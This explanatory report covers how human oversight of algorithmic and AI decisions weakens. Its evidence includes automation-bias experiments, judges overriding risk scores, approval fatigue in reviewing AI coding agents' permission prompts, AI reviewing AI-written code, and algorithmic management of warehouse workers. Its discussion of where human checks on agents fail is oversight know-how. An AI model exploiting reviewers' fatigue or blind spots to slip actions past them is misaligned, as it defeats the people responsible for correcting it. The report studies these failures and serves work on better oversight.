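The data don't fully justify the name. Someone who typed the chatbot's wrong answer may have thought about it and agreed, because it was the answer that tempts people anyway. Participants working alone got 54 per cent of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm that bad advice did, although it includes questions on which participants never opened the chat.

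Using the chatbot was reasonable, even though it was wrong about half the time. People who had it got about 51 per cent of the questions right overall, compared with 46 per cent for people without it. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot of different accuracy, they would do better on these questions with it than without it as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. The greater worry is that participants noticed so little. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without, and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

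The second study gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. Among people working alone, those with the time limit got 32.6 per cent of answers right, compared with 46.9 per cent for those without it. There is weaker evidence that time pressure also makes people worse at telling right advice from wrong. It made no reliable difference to this ability in the second study. An analysis that pooled all three studies found more surrender under time pressure, but with a very wide margin of error.

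The third study had 450 online participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | Study 1 | Study 3, no reward or feedback | Study 3, reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
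| Followed right advice, if consulted | 92.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice, if consulted | 79.8% | 80.0% | 57.7% |

With rewards and feedback, participants rejected wrong advice more than twice as often and accepted right advice slightly more often, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy, from 64.2 per cent when they worked alone to 45.5 per cent when the chatbot misled them. Over all the questions with a chatbot available, they scored 63.3 per cent, no better than they did alone. People who try hard are more accurate alone, so they need a better chatbot before they gain from it. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which one helped.

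Across the three studies, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow wrong advice, and people who did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to. But the participants were solving number puzzles for small prizes. Professionals, who have training and a case file, might be better at spotting errors, or at least more willing to disagree.

### Judges who overrule the score

Professionals are more willing to disagree with the machine. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score, which predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Most of these tools are simple formulas. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best known, weighs nine factors. In *Man and Machine*, a review of this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that judges often override the scores and that the scores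 have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The judges have some reason to doubt the tools. In one systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means the tool ranks every defendant correctly. Judges also see things the formula leaves out, such as signs of remorse. But they may react to things that predict little, such as a defendant's manner, or decide differently when they are tired.

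Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city improved outcomes when they departed from the algorithm's recommendations. Lenient judges release riskier people, so comparing misconduct rates alone would be unfair. Instead, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, was compared with the algorithm releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores. On this test, a judge who departs from the recommendations only to release more people will match the algorithm, while one who is worse at predicting misconduct will do worse.

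Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved on release, so Angelova and colleagues estimated it. Cases in this city reached judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. For each of many score cut-offs, the researchers took the defendants below it, measured how misconduct among those released changed from stricter to more lenient judges, and extrapolated to a judge who would release them all. The method depends on the extrapolation being accurate and on judges aiming only to prevent misconduct, the only aim the law allows them here. The results held under other ways of extrapolating and other definitions of misconduct.

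In a study of one city's judges, 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, so the city would want to keep their overrides.

By contrast, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports on a randomised trial in which giving a judge risk-score recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions. It also reports that replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. Both results could be right. The judge in the trial may have come from the strong minority, and the trial measured correct and incorrect bail decisions, while Angelova and colleagues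 measured misconduct at a fixed release rate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) used preliminary data from the same trial and found that showing the judge the Public Safety Assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. Because both papers draw on one trial, neither independently confirms the other.

Judges do respond to some recommendations. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. She suggests that judges face less blame if a released defendant goes on to offend, because they can point to the recommendation. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) also reports that adding recommendations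 changed judges' bail decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. If judges had used the software only for information, recommendations that added no information about the defendant should have made little difference.

### Rejecting good advice

Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city were rejecting advice that was better than their own judgement. Psychologists call one form of this algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. But Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest one way to reconcile these results. In their first two studies, nobody told participants when the chatbot had failed, and they kept following it. In the third, participants who received feedback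 learned of its errors and still accepted its correct advice at a high rate.

A participant in that study could also check a puzzle answer by working it out, so an error on one question did not have to reduce trust in the next. A judge cannot check a prediction of what someone will do next month. She also hears only about mistaken releases. A defendant who offends after release may end up in the news, but jailing one who would have behaved well leaves no evidence of the error. Angelova and colleagues found that after a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other defendants whose recorded details suggested low risk. This had no detectable effect on misconduct rates.

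Hiring managers show a similar weakness. Angelova and colleagues summarise research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations ended up with worse hires. Some overrides may still be right, but managers who override often are presumably also doing so when they don't know better than the algorithm.

The evidence on doctors in the same summary is mixed. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by differences in how patients respond to treatment. Finkelstein and colleagues found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, which may reflect knowledge that the guidelines leave out. When Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an algorithm's predictions, the radiologists were no more likely on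 average to make the correct decision unless they also had contextual information about the patient. Guidelines are not algorithmic systems in the way risk scores are, but all these doctors, like caseworkers, had to choose between a general rule and what they thought they knew about the patient.

### When two beat the better one

A weak decision-maker can improve just by copying a strong system, so it is easy for a person with a machine to do better than the person alone. A harder test is whether the pair outperforms whichever of the two is better alone. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so a reviewer improves on the system only if more than half of her overrides correct errors. If fraud software is right about 90 claims in 100 and a caseworker overrides ten at random, she will on average fix one mistake and make nine, leaving 82 right. She would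 need to fix five to break even. The more accurate the software, the fewer errors there are to find, and the better she must be at telling them apart from correct decisions.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 to compare people and AI working together with the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. On average, the pair did significantly worse, with losses in tasks where people had to decide something and gains in tasks that involved creating content. The pair usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but outperformed both when the people were better.

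That last contrast is to be expected. When a person and a system disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the more accurate of the two is right in most of their disagreements. A reviewer who is more accurate than the system can keep her own view in most disagreements and gain from the few in which she defers. A less accurate reviewer has to defer nearly every time, which people find hard. Douer and Meyer's students, for example, relied too much on their own reading of the rectangles.

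The meta-analysis covers systems that are now several years old. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall effect in either direction, which could reflect better systems, better experiments, or too few studies to detect an effect. The more lasting finding is that the effect depends on whether the person or the machine is stronger. Systems have improved a great deal since then, so the person should be the stronger one less often.

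Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model had outperformed both unaided people and the model. On factual questions, participants who asked the model more than one thing were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the gain may come from a simple strategy of answering when you know and deferring when you don't. This strategy involves no skill at catching the model's mistakes, and it works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so its advantage shrinks as models' knowledge grows.

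In one experiment, participants who looked up a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. So checking harder isn't enough if people start from the system's conclusion and look for material that supports it.

### Approving what an agent does

Someone who supervises an AI agent reviews a stream of actions and often can't form her own view of each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated check that can replace permission prompts, reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of those prompts. It calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the acceptance rate was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

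Careful users working with a well-behaved agent could produce either number, because most commands are harmless. The August post has stronger evidence, from 1,053 paid testers who worked through a coding session in a test environment. Once per session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused if the command came early in the session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts.

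Anthropic published this when it was replacing the prompts by default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer working on her own files, because their environment was set up for the study. Their 13.6 per cent is therefore probably a low estimate of what careful users catch. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, although people who saw 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw few. The programmer Willison (2026), writing about *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. He has no stake in the product, but he is giving his judgement rather than reporting a second test.

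The same users who accepted 97 per cent of permission prompts rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so a user can compare it with what she wants. A permission prompt shows one command in a language she may barely read, and it interrupts her while she is thinking about something else. Rejecting a plan shows that the user read it, but not necessarily that she caught an error, since she may have changed her mind.

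Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent also wears down the person doing it. An agent's user must pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe and guessing its consequences. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. The paper cites research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

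Over months, she may also lose the ability to do the work herself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare moments when it fails. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which repeated reliance on AI appeared to erode their ability to detect disease without it. The study was observational, so some other change in those clinics may have caused the decline.

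Mitchell and colleagues suggest a possible feedback loop. Developers often train systems on human approval, so if tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is a prediction in a position paper and has not yet been measured. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent requests permission to act. That difference is real, but people may still adapt. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, and a programmer who has worked with agents for a year may have learned which commands to check more carefully.

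### When review catches errors

Review works best when the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the strong and weak judges had similar years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. But in a survey, the strong judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, which the algorithm did not use, while the weak judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A benefits office that wants useful overrides should give caseworkers time to phone the claimant, because rereading the data behind the score will rarely reveal anything the software missed.

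The reviewer also has to find out when she was wrong. Participants in Shaw and Nave's third study learned this within seconds, but a caseworker may wait months for the result of an appeal, if anyone files one. An office could speed this up by investigating a random sample of her decisions, including claims where she and the software agreed. Otherwise she learns only about the errors that other people notice, as the bail judges do.

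Pressure to get it right can backfire if it rewards reviewers for avoiding blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Shaw and Nave's experiment paid participants only for correct answers, so they gained nothing by agreeing with the chatbot to avoid blame.

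Mitchell and colleagues propose that a reviewer record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that it influences her less. For high-stakes approvals, they would also have the software prompt her to explain her reasons, for instance by asking what assumption the approval rests on. They draw on earlier research on decision aids but don't test either idea on people supervising agents.

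Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions and access to a language model that was right 75 per cent of the time, and told them that it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. Making people think twice also makes them doubt the model's correct answers, which usually outnumber its wrong ones. If a model is right three times in four, a three-point loss in people's accuracy when it is right cancels a nine-point gain when it is wrong.

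Questions like these therefore suit decisions where a missed error does far more harm than a needless delay, such as stopping a family's rent money or deleting a customer database. If an agent asked them before every command, reviewers would soon start pasting in the same sentence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping routine actions so that a person can review a finished piece of work at once, while software checks whatever needs no judgement. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally.

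Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did with its testers. In a benefits office, a manager could add ten files with deliberate mistakes to a month's refusals and hold back the letters for those files. If caseworkers catch most of the planted mistakes they see before lunch but few of those they see after it, the manager learns that their checking gets worse later in the day, which the override rate alone would not show. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to rate staff. Caseworkers who expect that will start looking for the planted files instead of checking for mistakes.

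## Why do organisations hand over more decisions than anyone chose to?

An organisation can keep all its approval rules even as software comes to make most of its decisions. This happens partly because reviewers miss errors. Managers also choose how much to investigate, and Aghion and Tirole's theory of formal and real authority is built around that choice.

### How a subordinate comes to decide

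In their model, a principal hires a subordinate to help find a worthwhile project. The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, the subordinate has probability e, and each can raise their own probability by working harder. The principal has formal authority, so if she knows what the projects are worth, she picks the one she prefers. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither knows, they undertake no project.

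The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose the principal learns enough to judge for herself 60 per cent of the time (E = 0.6) and the subordinate 50 per cent of the time (e = 0.5). He then decides 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, of cases. Later she has more to supervise and learns enough only 10 per cent of the time, while he does so 95 per cent of the time. He now decides 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, of cases. She signs off every project in both periods, and nobody has changed her formal authority.

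The two probabilities tend to move in opposite directions, because each person has less reason to investigate when the other investigates more:

(1 − αe) × B = marginal cost of the principal's effort

(1 − E) × b = marginal cost of the subordinate's effort

A principal gains less by investigating when her subordinate knows more, and when his favourite project would give her more of what she would gain from her own. The less she investigates, the more often his own work settles the result, so he works harder to get the project he gains from most. A principal who gets busier therefore ends up with a better-informed subordinate, which gives her even less reason to check.

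She may be better off as a result. If B is 100 and α is 0.8, her expected gain is 76 in the first period and about 78 in the second, before counting the time she saves. If α is 0.5, her expected gain falls from 70 in the first period to about 53 in the second. So the harm depends on how far his aims differ from hers, and she has fewer chances to discover that difference once she has stopped looking.

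Urgency has a similar effect. When a product will soon be obsolete, each week of checking uses up a large part of its useful life, so the principal checks it only cursorily or not at all.

### Where software differs from a subordinate

Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm always overloads its managers somewhat, because subordinates show more initiative when their manager can't check everything. This argument doesn't hold for software, which doesn't work less when someone checks it. Software becomes better informed because the supplier releases a better version or the agency connects more records. An overloaded manager of software saves time, but she gives up control without getting any extra effort in return.

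A fraud score has no interests of its own, but its α may still be low. Its designers may have had other priorities, or past fraud cases may have been a poor guide to new ones, in which case its errors benefit nobody. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal can bring a subordinate's aims closer to hers by recruiting, training and setting rules. Park argues that a firm using a commercial language model has less scope for this because the vendor has already set the model's limits. He calls this "stacked delegation". He compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after the training that instils values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change.

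Managers also rarely hand over cases one at a time. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who sees only some features of each case and so must treat cases that look alike to her the same way. She hands over a whole category if the machine does better than she does on average across it.

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 renewal claims. In 50 of them the claimant has recently separated from a partner, which the file doesn't show. The software gets 98 per cent of the ordinary renewals right and 60 per cent of the separations. Caseworkers, who phone claimants, get 94 per cent of the ordinary renewals right and 90 per cent of the separations. The software would decide 961 claims correctly and the caseworkers 938, so the office hands over renewals. That includes the 50 separations, where the software makes 15 more mistakes than the caseworkers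 would have.

### Leaving the decision with the person

Unlike software, the people who work with it need a reason to make an effort. An article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the risk that people who rely on an AI system will stop paying attention. The theory it reports comes from *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), which considers a principal who can give a decision either to a person or to an AI system whose choices match her aims more closely. If she needs the person to gather information, she may do better to leave the decision with the person, who then has more reason to make the effort.

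For example, suppose software decides 80 per cent of claims correctly from the file alone. Given information from a phone call to the claimant, the software would get 95 per cent right and a caseworker 90 per cent. If caseworkers have the final say, they phone 60 per cent of claimants and follow the software on the rest, so the office gets 86 per cent of claims right. If the software has the final say, caseworkers see little point in phoning and call only 10 per cent of claimants, so the office gets 81.5 per cent right. The software is better than the caseworkers with or without the call, but the office gets more claims right when the caseworkers decide.

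This depends on the caseworkers using their authority. If they phone only 10 per cent of claimants even when they have the final say, the office gets 81 per cent right and might as well let the software decide. Athey and colleagues also find that an organisation that wants its staff to make an effort may invest less in the AI's reliability, or adopt a system that may be biased. This keeps people alert, but in a benefits office some of the errors would harm claimants.

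Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, argues that firms can get stuck in an "automation trap" because giving workers more authority benefits firms most when those workers have well-developed judgement. A firm whose workers have had little chance to develop it therefore sees little reason to give them more authority. The evidence for this is thin. Only 14 of the 120 papers Espinal Maya reviewed had direct evidence on how firms allocate decision authority. The paper's survey of Colombian manufacturers uses general management practices as a stand-in for how firms design work around AI.

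### When checking stops paying

A similar loss of control can follow from a sensible decision about costs. Reviewing a decision is worthwhile when:

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss per error > cost of the review

Suppose the software is wrong on 5 per cent of claims and each uncorrected error costs 400 euros. A reviewer catches half of the errors, and each review costs 4 euros. A review saves 10 euros on average, so it is worth doing. After an upgrade, the software is wrong on only 1 per cent of claims. A review now saves 2 euros on average and still costs 4, so the manager ends routine review. Decisions are now cheaper, so the agency also starts reassessing existing claims.

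| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Software errors | 50 | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 25 | 0 |
| Uncorrected errors | 25 | 200 |
| Uncorrected errors per 100 claims | 2.5 | 1 |

On these figures the manager is right, because reviewing all 20,000 claims would cost 80,000 euros and prevent only 40,000 euros of losses. Each claim is also less likely to go wrong than before. But there are eight times as many uncorrected errors, and no person has looked at any of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting how much AI output reaches reviewers, notes that better accuracy lowers the error rate but can raise the volume.

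The result also depends on whose losses the manager counts. If the 400 euros covers only the office's own costs and each wrong decision costs the family another 600, a review saves 5 euros in total and is worth doing, but an office that considers only its own budget will still stop reviewing.

Review can stop saving money even if the software doesn't improve. If the error rate stays at the original 5 per cent but reviewers catch only 20 per cent of errors instead of 50, perhaps because of approval fatigue, review saves 4 euros, the same as it costs. Once review ends, the office no longer counts errors. If a later update pushes the error rate back up to 5 per cent, the manager will still be relying on the old figure of 1 per cent.

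Individual reviewers make a rougher version of this calculation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a code change as a cost-benefit decision, and cites experiments in which people checked an AI's output more when checking took less effort or the cost of an error was more obvious. In the example, cutting the cost of a review from 4 euros to 1.50 euros would make reviewing worthwhile even at a 1 per cent error rate.

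### Code review as a bottleneck

This shift is easiest to see in software companies, which keep detailed records of who checks what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

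The company reached its target in the tenth month. It then had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

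The officer's target counted merged changes, so the company could meet it while people examined a smaller share of them. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect on output is uncertain.

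Reviewers may have dropped checks that seldom found anything, which the cost calculation would justify. But review also teaches colleagues how the code works, and the number of changes later undone does not measure that.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a similar account of its own work. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It calls human code review "a new bottleneck" and now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they can merge. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat site. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful,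 but the test doesn't show which errors people catch that Claude would miss.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring human review of code. As agents write code faster, the queue for review grows, and people under time pressure turn review into a formality, so the company loses both the speed and the check. The paper claims that agents can serve every purpose of review, including explaining the code to colleagues, at lower cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. This is a particular concern when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote. The rate at which changes were later undone stayed flat at He and colleagues' company, but this doesn't settle the argument, since a flaw that both the writing and the reviewing system missed might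 not have surfaced yet.

### Competitors who skip the check

Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to grow. In their model, automating a task gets cheaper as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because verification takes human time and experience. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm that deploys unchecked output keeps the gains, while others bear part of the risk.

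Competition can force a firm to stop checking decisions even when it would prefer to continue. A company that reviews 20,000 decisions at 4 euros each spends 80,000 euros that a less careful rival saves. Managers may also push their staff to use AI. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools, according to He and colleagues. Anthropic applies the argument about competition to itself, saying that a pause by one AI company would mainly change which company was in front. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the incentive it describes is real.

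Competition can also reward checking, if customers can tell checked work from unchecked work and will pay for the difference. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues advise companies to treat verification as a competitive advantage. A benefits claimant probably can't put the same pressure on an agency, because she can't take her claim elsewhere.

### Losing the skill to check

An organisation that hands over work also gives its staff less practice at it. The 2025 colonoscopy study that Shaw and Nave cite measured how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the rate fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards.

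That study was observational, but a randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about learning. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The experiment shows that people learned less while using AI, but it was a single short session and did not test whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

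Even so, the result bears on the "Missing Junior Loop" that Catalini and colleagues predict from a theoretical model. People become good reviewers by doing routine work first, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs will later have fewer people able to check the machines. From the same model, they also predict a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who write down what they know help to train their replacements.

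Losing skill may have only a modest effect on review at first. If a benefits reviewer's chance of catching an error fell by the same proportion as the Polish doctors' detection rate, it would go from 50 to about 39 per cent. At a 5 per cent error rate, each review would still save about 8 euros and cost 4 euros. The greater danger is that lost skill makes it harder to take the work back.

### Taking decisions back

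Aghion and Tirole describe delegation that can be reversed at a cost, whereas some people argue that delegation to software is a one-way process. Under "contingent delegation", a subordinate acts without prior approval, and the principal can evaluate the result later and stop it. She steps in only when she would gain more than intervening costs her. Their examples are a legislature that impeaches a president and investors who remove a company's managers through a takeover.

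An office can usually take decisions back from software, but it will tolerate some harm before it does. If hiring and training caseworkers again would cost 100,000 euros, the office will accept software that does up to 100,000 euros more damage than caseworkers would over the period it expects to need them. As experienced staff leave, that cost rises, so the office will tolerate worse software.

In August 2020 the government in England took only days to reverse a large delegation of decisions. It had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a formula to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had submitted. The formula lowered nearly 40 per cent of them. After four days of protest the government abandoned the formula and let students have their teachers' grades. It could do this quickly because schools had already sent in a grade for every student,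 so a complete set of human decisions was ready to use. By then, though, universities had turned some applicants away because of the lower grades.

The Swedish payments company Klarna gave some of its customer service work back to people. In 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that cutting costs had lowered quality, and that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The assistant stayed in use. Returning some of the work to people was probably fairly cheap, because many people can do customer service work and learn a new company's products quickly.

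He and colleagues' company would find it harder. AI tools wrote about 90 per cent of its pull requests by April 2026, and it has no parallel set of human-written changes. Just returning to its old workload per reviewer would take about twice as many reviewers or half as many changes.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes keeping an alternative available from the start. The organisation blends the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated process:

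decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

α is the weight on the AI, from 0 to 1, and is unrelated to Aghion and Tirole's α. It resembles the weight of advice, except that the organisation sets it in advance instead of measuring it afterwards. The organisation raises or lowers the weight as evidence about the AI's reliability comes in, and a weight of 0 returns the decision entirely to the reference process. In Dixon's simulations, this policy did better than five simpler ones when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved straight back towards the reference process did better.

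The formula works only if the organisation keeps the reference process running. In a benefits office, caseworkers could decide a random 2 per cent of claims from start to finish without seeing the software's result. Out of 20,000 claims, that would be 400, or 200 hours of work at half an hour each. This would keep some caseworkers practised at deciding claims and give the office a fresh set of human decisions each month to compare with the software's.

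## Who directs a company when software manages workers and advises its leaders?

When software takes over decisions, it also changes who controls whom inside a company. It does this most directly through algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe how platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people. A courier may never deal with a supervisor. Warehouses still have supervisors, so it is easier to see there what the software has taken over and what it has left to people.

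### A warning in an Amazon warehouse

Amazon's warehouses are unusually well documented because of American labour disputes and a French regulatory case. A worker who stores or collects goods carries a handheld scanner that shows her what to handle next and where it is. Amazon records the time of every scan, so it knows how many items she handles in an hour and how long she pauses between them.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, described this monitoring when it fined Amazon's French warehouse business in December 2023. One indicator flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, since rushing can cause mistakes. Another flagged scanners idle for ten minutes or more, and a third recorded pauses of one to ten minutes. Amazon disputed the CNIL's conclusions.

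The company then compares these records with its rules. Documents from a New York warehouse showed that a worker could get a written warning for 30 minutes of "time off task" in a day, and could be fired for three such days in a year or for two hours in a single day. In a letter about a Baltimore warehouse, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. About 300 people lost their jobs there for low productivity in just over a year. When the letter became public in 2019, Amazon said that supervisors could override the system and denied that dismissals were automatic. In 2021 it said it would average time off task over a longer period.

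The lawyer's letter and Amazon's later statement are compatible. Suppose one of the 80 people on a supervisor's shift has a 34-minute gap in her record, and she tells him that a conveyor had stopped. He can enter the reason and cancel the warning. But the software picked her out of the 80, the company decided what counts as time off task, and the warning stands if he is too busy to ask her about it. As a human on the loop, he can excuse individuals but cannot lower a target that is too high for everyone.

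How often he excuses people will also depend on whether he is penalized for it. The consultant Dan Leiva argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that reviewers need the authority to say the system is wrong and must not be penalized for using it. A supervisor whose bonus depends on his team's scan rate has that authority but stands to lose money by using it.

### How common such tools are

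*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, carried out by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, puts adoption of algorithmic management at 90 per cent in the United States and an average of 79 per cent in the European countries. The kinds of tool used differ more than these totals. In the United States, 55 per cent of firms monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6 per cent in Europe and 8 per cent in Japan.

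The managers said that the tools often improved their decisions and job satisfaction. They also complained that accountability was unclear, that the tools' logic was hard to follow, and that the tools did not protect workers' health well enough. Their praise is weak evidence that decisions improved, because they were judging their own. The complaints are more convincing because they come from people who otherwise like the tools. A supervisor who cannot follow the logic behind a warning has little basis for cancelling it. If the warning was wrong, he may not know whether the fault lies with him, the department that set the threshold or the software's supplier.

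Other surveys give very different totals. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites one in which algorithmic management affected 42.3 per cent of EU workers in 2024 and another in which only 14.5 per cent of firms used it. Part of the gap may arise because one survey counts workers and the other counts firms. If 14 firms in 100 use such software and have 300 staff each, while the other 86 have 50 each, the software reaches 49 per cent of workers. Definitions also differ, and EPRS attributes the OECD's higher figures to a broader definition. It finds that most current tools assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions, but that they often intensify work even when a person oversees them.

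### Does a say in the system help workers?

More intense work might do less harm if workers had some influence over the software. OECD's *AI and work* reports that workers tend to have better outcomes where employers consult and train them, based on surveys of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. The surveys cannot show that consultation caused the difference, because they relied on people's own accounts and consultation was not assigned at random. Employers that consult their staff about new software probably treat them better in other ways too.

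Being consulted is also different from having authority. A warehouse worker might help choose the scanning system and still have no way to contest a warning. Research has mostly overlooked this difference. Most of the 87 papers in Espinal Maya's review dealt with psychological and social outcomes at work, and few looked at who has the authority to make decisions.

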